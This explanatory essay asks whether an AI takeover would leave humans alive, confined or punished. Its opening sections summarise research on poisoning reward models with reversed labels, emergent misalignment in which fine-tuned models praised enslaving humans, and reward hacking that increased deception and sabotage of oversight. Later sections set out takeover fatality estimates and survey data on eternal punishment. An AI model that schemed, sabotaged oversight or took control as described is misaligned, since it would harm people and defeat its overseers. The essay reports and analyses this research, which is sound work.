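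Many developers now train language models with a reward model, a separate network that gives each answer a score. It learns from pairs of answers in which one is labelled as better. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, give the usual formula for the error that training tries to reduce:

error = −log σ(score of the better answer − score of the worse answer)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two scores matters, which supports the view that value is comparative. If someone swaps the labels, the same procedure teaches the opposite preference.

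Puri and Prakash deliberately trained two widely used reward models to prefer harmful advice, giving each 1,000 pairs of answers about either medicine or finance with the harmful answer labelled as better. Before this training, neither model preferred the harmful answer in any of the test pairs. Afterwards, the one built on Meta's Llama preferred it in 86% to 97% of pairs across seven other subjects, such as law, careers and home safety. Its score on a standard test of reward models fell by only about five points. When the researchers instead trained it to prefer politer medical advice, it chose the harmful answer in fewer than 10% of pairs.

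The reversal was incomplete, though. The original model scored good advice an average of 37 points above harmful advice, whereas the altered models scored harmful advice only about three points above good advice. On broader questions, including one about what the model would do as ruler of the world, the altered models scored the harmful answer higher in 17% or 37% of pairs, depending on the training subject. Reversing the labels on one narrow subject can therefore lead a model to score some harmful answers higher well beyond that subject. The researchers reversed the labels deliberately, but they note that developers often download reward models from public collections, where someone could plant an altered one.

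### Narrow training and broad malice

Reversed labels explicitly teach a model to prefer harm. In 2025 Jan Betley and his colleagues reported a stranger result, in which a model learned a narrow bad habit and then gave malicious answers about unrelated things. They called this emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original experiment and adds new ones. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, using 6,000 programming requests answered with code that contained security flaws. The answers did not mention the flaws.

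The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of ordinary questions unrelated to programming. These answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, dangerous advice, and praise for Nazi ideology. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions. The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models showed almost no effect.

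Comparison groups helped narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests. Training on the same insecure code did not have it either when the user had asked for such code, for example to teach a security class. Since the code was the same, the researchers suggested that the effect depends on the apparent intention behind the answers. In a further experiment, they trained models on number sequences written by a model instructed to be evil. The sequences often included numbers such as 666. This training also produced malicious answers, especially when the test questions had the same format as the training data.

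These answers look more like a near miss than like the work of a paperclip maker. The training damaged one part of a helpful model's behaviour, and the model became recognisably hostile to people rather than indifferent or prone to random errors. Researchers still dispute why this happens.

In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trace emergent misalignment to characters the model had learned before the extra training. They split the model's internal activity into separate patterns and found one, which they called a "toxic persona", that was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening this pattern made an ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. The effect also appeared when they rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers. Because a reward is just a number and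 carries little information, they suspected that the training was drawing on something the model already contained.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the source of such patterns and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful power. Training on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but training on questions and answers based on them did. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking a group of these patterns during training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and that adding them to an untouched model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

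Other results suggest that the idea of a hidden villain is too simple. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar various questions were to the training data in the model's internal representation before the extra training. The closer a question was, the more malicious the answer tended to be afterwards, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. Rewriting the same material in a different format, such as code instead of advice, roughly halved the effect. On this account, the misalignment spreads from the training data to similar questions, which is much less like reversing a whole system of values.

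The training method also matters. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained the same model on insecure code in two ways. Training a small add-on to the model led to 3.4% misaligned answers, while adjusting the whole model led to 0.3%. When they trained a model on bad medical advice and steered it away from the supposed persona, misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%. The patterns influence behaviour in the models tested, but removing them does not reliably fix misalignment.

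It is also unclear how easily developers can undo the damage. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to eliminate the misalignment caused by insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) saw a similarly quick recovery in another model, but the recovery largely disappeared once they made the good and bad answers equally long. They reproduced the original effect but consider the evidence for it less robust than earlier papers claimed. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues in which common remedies hid the misalignment from general tests, but it still appeared on questions resembling the training data.

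Most of these experiments used material that researchers had designed to be bad. Reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task, is closer to what might go wrong in ordinary training. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that it increased misalignment in a simple test environment. Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment after reward hacking on real coding tasks, but found more deception and more sabotage of oversight.

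### What a text answer does not show about goals

A model can write that humans should be enslaved without having that as a goal. The prompt may have asked what it would do as ruler of the world, and fiction contains many answers to that question. A model with that goal would pursue it consistently across different situations, even when doing so meant giving up something else. But even the misaligned GPT-4o gave acceptable answers to most of the test questions.

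Other language models usually do the scoring, which adds some uncertainty. Drake and Eberstadt found that the automated scores matched their own on all 100 answers they checked. Li and colleagues, who used a finer scale, found a correlation of only about 0.6 between human and automated scores.

Some evidence suggests that emergent misalignment is more than role-play. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) measured whether a model internally represents a statement as true or false. Instructing a model to play a historical figure, or training it on examples of one, changed its answers but hardly changed this measure. Emergent misalignment, by contrast, moved false claims about historical atrocities noticeably towards "true", and the misaligned model defended false statements 56% of the time when challenged. *Emergently Misaligned Language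 Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that such models describe themselves as more harmful, and less so after corrective training.

But a model can change what it represents as true without forming a plan for the people it talks about. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal, and they caution that their tests may not predict a model's ability to cause harm in practice. The near misses that Tomasik describes require a system with a lasting goal and enough power to impose it on the world. The experiments show that training can accidentally turn a helpful model hostile, but they don't show that the hostility would last or that the model would choose to keep anyone alive.

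## Kept alive but confined or forced to work

The second premise is that a misaligned AI might keep people alive. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an indifferent one would not. Living things contain energy that the AI could use, and although the Sun contains far more, the AI can take both. If it surrounds the Sun with machinery to collect the light, Earth freezes even if the AI never touches anything alive. People who built one superintelligence could also build a rival, and Soares thinks killing them would be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent this. For anyone to survive, the AI must have a reason to keep people alive rather than use the same matter and energy for something else.

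### Reasons to keep people

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, discusses two such reasons in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). The AI might care slightly about people because of preferences it acquired in training, or someone else might offer it something in return for keeping them alive. The offer could come from aliens whom the AI expects to meet. It could also come through "acausal trade", in which parties who can never communicate each predict what the other would do and act as if they had made a deal. Christiano gives an example in a comment below Soares's post. Humans who kept control of their world could simulate AIs that falsely believe they have defeated humanity, and reward those that behave kindly. An AI that really had won could not rule out being in such a simulation, so it might spare people just in case. Soares says a related theory of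 cooperation between distant agents has always looked like "mumbojumbo" to him.

An AI might also keep people alive because they are useful. Without enough robots, it would need them to run power stations and factories. It might study them, or hold them hostage to make governments back down. An intent-aligned AI would keep people alive if its controllers ordered it to, whether they wanted subjects, workers or someone to punish.

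Most of these uses would not last. Research requires only a sample of people. Hostages are valuable only while somebody who cares about them still has something to give up. Soares compares workers to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car and which remain largely because some people like them. He expects a sufficiently capable AI to stop trading with people once it can turn their atoms into a better trading partner. Care, outside payment and obedience to a ruler could be longer-lasting reasons to keep people alive, because a better machine would not remove those reasons.

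### Would a takeover leave survivors?

Christiano agreed with Soares that an AI takeover might kill billions of people, but put the chance nearer 50% than 99%. He estimated that keeping Earth habitable would delay an AI's expansion by about a month, losing it between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually reach. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on wild places, fictional characters and gods that they doubt exist. If keeping humans alive takes so small a share of an AI's resources, even a very weak preference for or against their survival could determine whether it does so.

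Christiano considered complete indifference a less likely cause of death than three others. AIs at war with one another might have to grab resources quickly. A weak AI might be unable to make people harmless without killing them. Or an AI might have a goal incompatible with human survival, such as turning Earth into a giant data centre.

Soares replied that he thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but he expected it to build an improved imitation of them, which he would not count as survival. He said he was not confidently ruling out a small human future on an asteroid converted into a computer, or in an alien zoo, but this mattered little to him compared with the loss of the rest of the universe. Another commenter objected that most people care more about whether they and their families will die than about who gets the distant galaxies.

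Greenblatt's first estimate, also posted below Soares's article, was a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people. He later lowered it to about 20%. His 2025 notes, which he calls "pretty low-effort", break the estimate down by cause:

| Cause of death after a takeover | Chance of mass death | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth that makes Earth uninhabitable | 25% | 15% |
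| An active wish to kill people or alter them drastically | 8% | 4% |
| The struggle for power itself | No single figure, but about 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The chances of extinction add up to roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, which adds about 26 percentage points. He therefore expects a takeover to kill about half of everyone alive.

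The figure for industrial growth depends on how likely an AI is to care at least slightly about keeping people alive. Greenblatt thought this was about 85% likely, and that there was about a 20% chance that such a motive would not be enough. The AI might be unwilling to accept a delay, or too busy racing other AIs. It might also neglect to keep people alive, much as human organisations neglect tiny priorities even when they need few resources.

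In the discussion below *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he became less optimistic, raising his estimate of the chance that industrial growth kills most people to about 35% and putting the chance that it causes something like extinction at about 25%. He now thought it only 35% likely that an AI would care enough, for its own reasons, to spend even one ten-billionth of its resources on keeping people alive. He thought it 75% likely that an offer from outside parties would give it the incentive to do so, provided that the AI took acausal trade seriously and nobody offered more for some other outcome. A reader of the Redwood version put the chance that an AI would have any of these motives at 10–15% at most.

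Much of the disagreement is about what it means to care slightly. A commenter pointed out that a billionth of the reachable universe might still be a whole galaxy. Someone who likes peaches much more than apples buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might prefer a world with humans if everything else were equal, but give them up for one more galaxy. Greenblatt answered that he meant being willing to give up a small share of one's resources, however rich one is. He said few people would kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy, even among those who usually judge actions by their results. His argument works if AIs develop some respect for beings that already exist, but fails if they care only about how matter ends up arranged.

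These estimates do not measure the chance of a fate worse than death. Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI alters them without their consent in a way they would consider as bad as death or worse, so his figure for deaths includes some such fates. He also notes that people could suffer comparable fates without dying in his sense, but gives no probability for this. He excludes AIs controlled by a group of humans, so his figures leave out cruel rulers who use AI. All his figures assume that a takeover has happened. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), this year's International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control, although some AI agents have recently acted maliciously on their own.

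### Confined for their own safety

Suppose an AI does care about people, but in the wrong way. Its goal is to maximise the number of years they live, and it gives liberty no weight. If the risk of death is the same every year, then:

average years lived = 1 ÷ yearly risk of death

A free person with a yearly risk of 1% lives 100 years on average. Someone confined to a safe building, with a risk of 0.1%, lives 1,000 years. Confinement scores ten times better, so the AI locks everyone up. (The example assumes that medicine has stopped ageing, since the yearly risk of death now rises steeply as people get older.)

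If the AI also values liberty, a free year can count as 1 and a confined year as c, so freedom scores 100 and confinement scores 1,000 × c. Freedom scores higher only if c is below 0.1, so liberty must make up more than nine tenths of the value of a free year. If it makes up half, confinement still scores higher, by 500 to 100.

How much weight liberty needs depends on how much safer confinement is. If better technology cut the risk in confinement to 0.01%, people there would live 10,000 years on average, and liberty would have to make up more than 99% of the value of a year. Technology could also make free life safer. If the risk outside fell to 0.2% while the risk inside stayed at 0.1%, free people would live 500 years on average, and liberty would have to make up a little over half the value of a year. An AI that gave liberty no weight would confine people for any gain in safety.

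A designer could avoid this problem by forbidding the AI to confine people without their consent, instead of letting it trade their liberty against other goals. The AI could also learn from people's choices. People drive, climb mountains and go swimming although staying at home would be safer, so an AI that respected their choices would not treat a longer life as more important than everything else.

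Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947) describes a society under this kind of protection. Its robots exist to serve people and guard them from harm. They take over all work, forbid any activity that might cause an injury, and operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy. The robots do this because they pursue one reasonable aim without weighing it against anything else, not because they are cruel or indifferent, and nobody can make them stop.

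The AI in the calculation would not operate on anyone to make them happy, because happiness does not affect its score. It would have some reason to prevent misery, but only if the misery shortened lives. It would also have a reason to stop people from leaving, since leaving would raise their risk of death.

### Exhibits, pets and imitations

An AI might like having people around, as some people like having horses around. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this possibility in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that such an AI would leave people as they are. It might edit them to suit its tastes, just as humans who want to preserve nature might still edit out parasites that cause terrible pain.

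Yudkowsky and Soares give other examples of how an AI's concern for people could go wrong. An AI might keep people apart so that they couldn't kill each other, or hold them to the moral views of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might build them a small world and grant all their wishes, including those for spite and revenge. Or it might copy their brains into a simulation and leave them alone there, and whoever first learned to control the simulation would become a permanent dictator. In these last two cases, the cruelty would come from other people, and the AI would fail to stop it. They stress that these are illustrations, not predictions, and think an AI would probably not keep people at all.

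One reason is that an AI might want only the appearance or behaviour of people, in which case imitations would satisfy it just as well and it would have no reason to keep real ones. In a parable by Soares, which he and Yudkowsky reprint in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an AI burns everyone for fuel and fills galaxies with vaguely human-shaped puppets. The puppets satisfy drives it picked up in training, and no conscious being watches them. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes makes a milder comparison, to someone who wants a pet and is content with a plush toy.

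Keeping people to sell to aliens would not guarantee them a normal life either. Another commenter expected some buyers to be curious collectors who preferred stored copies, and others to provide a pleasant zoo designed partly for the buyers' own purposes. Greenblatt agreed that a copy nobody ever runs counts as dead, but he thought an AI with any motive to run copies would do so, because running them takes so few resources. He also expected many buyers to care about what people wanted, and argued that keeping bodies alive would take only slightly more resources than making copies.

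### When forced labour would pay

A captor who keeps workers purely for profit has to compare them with machines. Suppose a worker's output is worth 300 a year, and food, shelter and guards cost 100. The captor gains 200 a year, so the worker is worth keeping if there is no alternative. Then suppose a machine that does the same work becomes available, costing 600 to build and 40 a year to run. It saves 60 a year, so it pays for itself in ten years. If it lasts twenty, the captor replaces the worker.

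The value of the output doesn't affect this choice, because the machine produces the same thing. A highly skilled worker is therefore no safer than an unskilled one if a machine can do either job more cheaply. As machines get cheaper to build, replacement comes sooner. If the machine took only 60 to build, it would pay for itself within a year.

Soares assumed that monitoring people would be harder than killing them, but a commenter replied that several superintelligent guards per person would take far fewer resources than the person's food. The AI would give up more by not using the matter in people and their supplies for other work. A participant in the discussion of Greenblatt's notes assumed that a person needs about 100 times their own weight in supplies and equipment. On the participant's deliberately low estimate of how much computing a kilogram of matter could do, that much matter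 could do in one second what all today's computers do in about three billion years. The figure is extremely rough, and no AI could build such a computer soon after a takeover, but it shows why a superintelligence would be unlikely to want human workers for long.

An AI that can seize people's land and food and use them better has no need to trade with them. Economists might object by citing comparative advantage, the principle that even a very productive party gains from trading with a less productive one because each can concentrate on what it does relatively well. This explains why a rich country trades with a poor one, but it assumes that the poor country keeps its own land and food. If an AI can take these, the principle gives it no reason to feed its workers.

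Forced labour for profit would probably be temporary. It might begin if an AI gained power before it had enough robots to maintain its own hardware, and end once it had them. That could mean years of servitude, though not the endless servitude depicted in fiction. People might not be freed afterwards, because an AI that had kept them alive only for their work would no longer have a reason to do so.

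Servitude could last if an AI wanted domination for its own sake, just as a ruler who enjoys having subjects would not replace them with machines just because machines work better. An AI could have such a goal if it had learned to value human obedience. The labour might then continue even if it were useless, because its purpose would be to show who was in charge. A misaligned version of GPT-4o produced statements that AI should enslave humans, but such statements don't establish a lasting goal.

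An AI would have the same motive for forcing digital minds to work as for forcing biological humans, but copied human minds would take few resources to run and duplicate. They might need fewer resources than robots or newly designed programs for a long time, especially if the world had learned to copy brains before it could build better software. But a superintelligence would itself be better software, so it would have little use for human copies. The digital workers it kept longest would more likely be programs designed for their tasks. If those programs could suffer, their servitude might last as long as the work did, but it would not involve anyone now alive.

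### Worse than death, or merely unfree

Being unfree does not by itself make a life worse than death. The table compares the main cases by the features that matter most, assuming that nobody deliberately makes the captives miserable unless their misery serves the stated purpose.

| Life | Ordinary days | Control and way out | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone on Earth without political power | Much like now, perhaps better | People run their own lives but not the world | Merely unfree |
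| Confined for safety, with company and things to do | Safe and restricted | Small daily choices, no release | Merely unfree for most people |
| Confined for safety, alone | Safe and possibly desolate | Little control, no release | Could be worse than death |
| An exhibit or pet | As good as the keeper's tastes allow | Some freedom within limits, no release | Usually merely unfree, unless the keeper alters people |
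| A human worker, kept for profit | Hard, but good enough to keep them working | Little control, perhaps no release | Bad but probably temporary |
| A digital worker | Whatever the owner chooses | Possibly no control and no release | Could be far worse than death |
| A hostage | Bad enough to make the threat work | No control, but possible release | Could be worse than death while it lasts |

The mildest case resembles the one in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, which argues that humanity will probably survive with little power but a good quality of life. People would lose control of their future, which many would consider a catastrophe. But if their daily lives were good, living would still be better for them than dying.

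Protective confinement is harder to judge because the same goal could produce very different lives. Confining people to a pleasant town for a thousand years would be a grave loss of liberty, but people adapt to severe restrictions when they have company and some control over how they spend the day. Solitary confinement for as long would deprive them of both. An AI that counted only years lived would score the two the same and might choose whichever was safer.

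A captor who relies on human workers has a reason to limit their mistreatment, since exhausted or hopeless people work badly. That reason is weaker for digital workers. If an owner can restart a mind from an earlier copy, it can wear out one copy after another without losing the worker's skills. Any relief would then depend on the owner's goodwill, or on a design that produced good work without pain.

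Hostage-taking is the clearest case in which an AI would have a reason to make someone's life bad. Greenblatt mentions threats as a way people could suffer fates worse than death, though he thinks an AI is unlikely to have active motives to harm people at all. Making hostages suffer would also be useful to the AI only while the threat could change what someone else did.

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes expected many people to find life as an uploaded mind in an alien zoo more frightening than ordinary death. But people who haven't lived with a condition often rate it worse than those who have, and such a life could be strange without being miserable.

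### The price of comfort

An AI that is already keeping people alive would need almost no extra resources to make them comfortable. Greenblatt estimates that preserving the whole of Earth would take less than a billionth of an AI's eventual resources, and that keeping people alive only as uploads might take about a trillionth. Gardens, music and company would add very little. It therefore seems strange to imagine a superintelligence keeping captives for a thousand years without ever improving their conditions.

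But being able to keep people comfortable with few resources doesn't give an AI a reason to do it. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky estimates that an AI collecting the Sun's energy would lose only 0.000000045% of it by letting sunlight reach Earth. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be about $77, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who wants it. Yudkowsky is discussing whether an AI would let humans survive, but his argument applies equally to whether it would keep them comfortable.

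The comparison is weaker for captives than for strangers asking for money, because an AI that keeps people alive already has some motive that involves them. Whether that motive extends to their comfort depends on exactly what the AI values. An example from the reader who commented on Redwood's site can be adapted to show this. An AI loses 1 point for every person it kills, gains 10 for giving humanity a star, and gains 1,000 for using the star itself. It would lose eight billion points by killing eight billion people, so it spares them but keeps the stars. The reader supposes these people would plausibly be happy, but the scoring doesn't reward happiness.

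If the AI also gained a hundredth of a point for each comfortable person, keeping eight billion people comfortable would earn it 80 million points, as much as it could gain from using 80,000 stars. Even a tiny concern for people's comfort would therefore be enough for the AI to provide it. Without any such concern, their conditions would depend on chance or on whatever kept them alive with the fewest resources.

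An AI that could make people comfortable using very few resources could make them miserable just as easily, so even a weak wish to help or harm them would matter a great deal. Neglect could still produce bad lives, particularly for people confined alone. But a captor that spent years withholding comfort that was easy to provide, from people who were asking for it, would usually have to want them to go without.

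## Retribution and punishment without end

A captor might make people go without comfort because it believed they deserved to. *Retributivism* is the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer and that their suffering is good in itself. A retributivist would see a reason to punish a murderer even if he could never hurt anyone again and nobody else would ever learn what happened to him.

Other common reasons for punishment do not apply in that case. Deterrence works by making people fear the penalty, so a secret punishment deters nobody. Incapacitation keeps a dangerous person away from potential victims, and a comfortable locked house can do that as well as a harsh prison. Revenge resembles retribution, but an avenger acts because he or his own people were injured, and may continue until he is no longer angry. A sadist enjoys others' suffering whether or not they have done anything wrong.

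The differences between motives for punishment matter more as the punisher becomes more powerful. A superintelligent AI could probably stop dangerous people from hurting anyone without treating them harshly, and would have little need to frighten everyone else. Retribution, revenge and sadism could still give it, or the people it obeyed, a reason to make someone's life bad.

Retribution also has a respectable place in the law. The philosopher Rebecca Roache, in *The future of punishment* (2014), calls it the main motive of justice systems like Britain's, though they combine it with others. A prison term, for example, deters other people and imposes a hardship that the offender deserves. She argues that even people who judge punishment by its results care whether it is deserved, since few of them would frame an innocent person for murder to deter real murderers. She also sees something respectful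 in retribution, because it doesn't use offenders as a means to another end.

### Why desert sets a limit

Retributivists normally hold that a punishment must be proportional to the crime. A thief deserves less than a murderer, and someone who has undergone the whole of a deserved punishment deserves no more. If D is the total hardship that a crime deserves, and s is the hardship of one year in prison, then:

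length of sentence in years = D ÷ s

A milder prison requires a longer sentence to deliver the deserved punishment, D, but the sentence still ends if D is finite. If every year is equally hard, an endless sentence eventually exceeds any finite D, however terrible the crime. A retributivist who accepts proportionality should therefore reject an endless sentence because it is more than the offender deserves, just as hanging is more than a shoplifter deserves.

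Someone could avoid this conclusion by claiming that some guilt is infinite, as some defenders of hell do. Hardship might also fade fast enough for the total to stay finite. If each year were half as hard as the one before, the total hardship of an endless sentence would be only twice that of the first year (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2). But a punisher who wanted prisoners to suffer would be unlikely to let them adapt so completely.

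Proportionality protects much less against sentences that are finite but enormously long. If one murder deserves thirty years and sentences run one after another, a ruler responsible for a million murders deserves thirty million years. Courts have never had to decide whether to enforce such a sentence in full, because the ruler would die first.

Many retributivists also accept limits on punishment that don't depend on what the offender deserves, such as a ban on torture. Roache points out that these limits can conflict with proportionality. If someone tortured a child, for example, rules against inhumane punishment make it hard to impose a punishment as severe as the crime seems to deserve. David Wallace, commenting on an earlier post of hers, argued that Britain has already settled this conflict. In his view, Britain has given up the idea that an offender's suffering must match the victim's,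 because it has always had cruel punishments available and refuses to use them even on cruel people.

### How retributive ordinary judgements are

Psychologists can separate people's motives for punishment by varying one fact at a time about an imaginary crime. If people lengthen the sentence when the harm was greater, but not when the case will get more publicity or the offender is more likely to reoffend, they are punishing according to what the offender deserves rather than to deter others or protect the public. The essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026) cites Carlsmith (2006) and Goodwin and Gromet (2014) for the claim that most people's intuitions about punishment are at least partly retributive.

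According to the essay, most people want to punish only a relatively small number of serious wrongdoers and don't favour extreme or permanent suffering. Fanaticism could remove both limits, because fanatics may regard everyone who disagrees with them as irredeemably evil.

Retributive feelings do not depend on religion. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* with his own fantasy of making Hitler suffer, which he insists he would never want to act on. Officially secular regimes, including those of Stalin, Mao and the Khmer Rouge, ran prisons and camps whose cruelty often seemed to go beyond what deterrence, interrogation or social control required. The essay takes this as a sign of retributive motives, but the cruelty could also have come from sadistic guards or from officials who were afraid of looking lenient. A future secular regime might treat people it called traitors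 or counterrevolutionaries the same way, and advanced AI could allow the punishment to continue for much longer.

### What ends a punishment today

Even a punisher with no moral limits faces practical ones. Prisoners die, and keeping them alive costs money. Guards and officials get tired, feel pity or retire, and their successors may not share their anger. Most sentences also have an end date, or an authority can shorten them.

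In *Enhanced punishment*, an August 2013 post on an Oxford ethics blog, Roache considered how technology might weaken these limits. A mother and stepfather had just received life sentences, with a minimum of thirty years in prison, for murdering a four-year-old boy. Roache called this punishment "almost laughably inadequate". She thought it was the most severe sentence available in Britain, but later accepted readers' correction that courts there can also imprison a murderer for life with no chance of parole.

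Treatments that stopped ageing could make a life sentence last several hundred years. This would be expensive, though Roache thought the contributions of a longer-lived workforce might cover the cost. Uploading a prisoner's mind to a computer would be much cheaper. A mind running a million times faster than normal would live through a thousand years in less than nine hours. Roache also discussed ways of making time seem to pass more slowly, and robot guards, which, unlike human guards, would not need prisoners to be fairly content to manage them safely.

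Her prisoner's thousand-year sentence would still end. After that, a few more hours of computer time would provide several hundred years of rehabilitation, and the prisoner might return to the real world the same day. An AI could enforce that release date as reliably as it could enforce a sentence with no release. Value lock-in is the greater danger, because a permanent regime would remove the chance of a later government pardoning prisoners whom an earlier one had condemned.

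Uploading also creates a particular problem for retributivists. If the process only copies a brain, the person who committed the crime escapes punishment, and a copy that merely remembers the crime serves the sentence. Roache doubted that philosophers would ever settle such questions well enough for anyone to use uploading as a punishment.

Prison could also become harsher without anyone intending it. Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Roache's, commented on her post that courts sometimes impose fixed terms so long that they amount to life sentences. If life extension became ordinary medicine, someone sentenced to 1,000 years might serve the full term instead of dying after 30. Roache thought that denying prisoners the treatment once it was widely available would probably be inhumane too. The Next Web (2018) reported her warning that prison could become more draconian "by default" if nobody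 considered these questions in advance.

### Objections to thousand-year sentences

Some critics questioned whether a longer life in prison would be a punishment at all. Owen Schaefer, commenting on Roache's post, noted that most convicts try hard to avoid execution even when the alternative is life imprisonment, so keeping prisoners alive for longer might do them a favour. The state could ensure that the extra years harmed them by making those years not worth living, but that would be psychological torture. Roache replied that she did not condone making prisoners' lives so bad. In a later interview with Aeon, she and her colleagues discussed a thousand-year sentence served entirely in the mind. She also told Aeon that prisoners on death row usually appeal for life sentences instead, which suggests that extending a prisoner's life could make the punishment more lenient. Beccaria and Mill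 had disagreed about the same comparison between execution and imprisonment, though they considered prison terms of decades, not centuries.

In *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment* (2014), Luke Davies called a sentence many times longer than a normal life grossly inhumane, and expected it to make a prisoner's life no longer worth living. He argued that slowing a prisoner's sense of time would be torture, because events outside could not keep up with the prisoner's mind, leaving the person alone with their thoughts. Sandberg answered that the effect of very long sentences is a question of fact, and that people adapt better than outsiders expect and find hope in small things. Davies agreed to change his view if the evidence went against him. He also thought a sentence of several centuries might be acceptable in a society where everybody lived that long.

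Sandberg's answer fits the surveys of people living with severe illness, but a punisher who wanted the suffering to continue could keep changing the conditions so that prisoners never adapted. A punisher who accepted proportionality would have to stop once the prisoner had suffered enough, so the most dangerous punisher would be one who believed that wrongdoers deserve to suffer but recognized no limit on how much.

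Ari Schulman, in The New Atlantis, accused Roache of arguing for these punishments while claiming only to explore them, and complained that she raised no ethical objections in her original post. Roache answered that she endorsed none of them and wanted people to assess such ideas before the technology arrived. She admitted the post was much more emotional than her usual writing, and said she did not think it was virtuous to indulge one's "eye for an eye" intuitions. The exchange shows how easily a shocking crime can make an extreme punishment seem reasonable for a time, even to a professional philosopher.

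### A survey on eternal punishment

To find out how many people want punishment without end, the researchers behind *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. They analysed the answers of the 1,084 who met their standards for careful and honest responses. Respondents rated three statements on a seven-point scale, and the researchers counted a rating of 5 or more as agreement:

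- *Create hell*: if hell did not exist, or ceased to exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever".
- *Would create system*: the respondent, if able to, would "create a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever".
- *Want system*: the world should have such a system.

People often agree with a strongly worded statement without thinking through what it means. The researchers therefore focused on respondents who also gave matching answers to two other questions. Asked how long the most evil people should experience extreme pain, these respondents chose "Forever" over options ranging from "Not at all" to "Millions of years". Asked what proportion of the world's people deserve unbearable pain forever, they answered at least 1%, or about 80 million people. The researchers called respondents who met all three conditions "consistent and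 concerning".

| Statement | Agreed (US, UK) | Agreed (China, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Turkey) | Met all three conditions (US, UK, Pakistan) | Met all three conditions (China, Saudi Arabia, Turkey) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create hell | 18–20% | 51–57% | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| Want system | 13–18% | 39–53% | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| Would create system | 15% | 35–52% | 7–11% | 16–23% |

The additional questions made a large difference. In Pakistan, 51% of respondents agreed with creating a hell, but only 25% also chose "Forever", and only 10.5% gave both of those answers and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved it.

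Across all six countries, more than half of respondents said that at least 1% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, and a quarter said 7% or more. Seven per cent of humanity is more than 500 million people, far more than the number of history's worst murderers. Religion alone does not explain the differences between countries. China was in the higher group and the United Kingdom in the lower one, although most people in both are atheist or agnostic. Pakistan, which is mostly Muslim, was also in the lower group.

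People who wanted to create a hell also tended to score higher for sadism, with a correlation of 0.25, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The researchers chose a sadism questionnaire that does not mention anyone deserving to suffer, so that the two measures would not overlap. Correlations with questions about fanaticism ranged from 0.26 to 0.37. The highest was with the view that society should always follow the respondent's core beliefs, whether or not other people agree. These correlations are modest. Squaring them gives a rough measure of how much two rankings have in common, about 6% for sadism and at most 14% for fanaticism. Many people who endorsed eternal punishment must therefore have been neither especially sadistic nor especially fanatical.

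### How much the answers mean

The researchers excluded about 65% of the people they surveyed. Respondents had to pass two attention checks, say that they had answered honestly and give a plausible age. They also could not contradict themselves by giving percentages that added up to more than 110% when asked how many people deserved extremely happy lives and how many deserved endless pain. In Pakistan, only 13% of respondents met all these criteria. Such heavy filtering could leave an unusual group, but the researchers report that the results held up under both looser and stricter criteria, though a stricter sample of 748 people was somewhat less retributive.

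Random clicking cannot explain the main figures. Someone choosing at random would agree with a given statement three times in seven and choose "Forever" from the eleven durations one time in eleven. Even if every random answer about humanity were at least 1%, only about 4% of random respondents would meet all three conditions (3/7 × 1/11 ≈ 0.039). People who agree with almost anything are a bigger problem, and they may be more common in some countries than in others.

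The samples came from online survey sites, and none represents a whole country. In one American sample, 39% of people were atheist or agnostic, compared with about 14% in another that was closer to the national figure. The researchers used professional translators, but words such as "evil" and "deserving" may still mean different things in different languages. These problems make comparisons between countries particularly doubtful.

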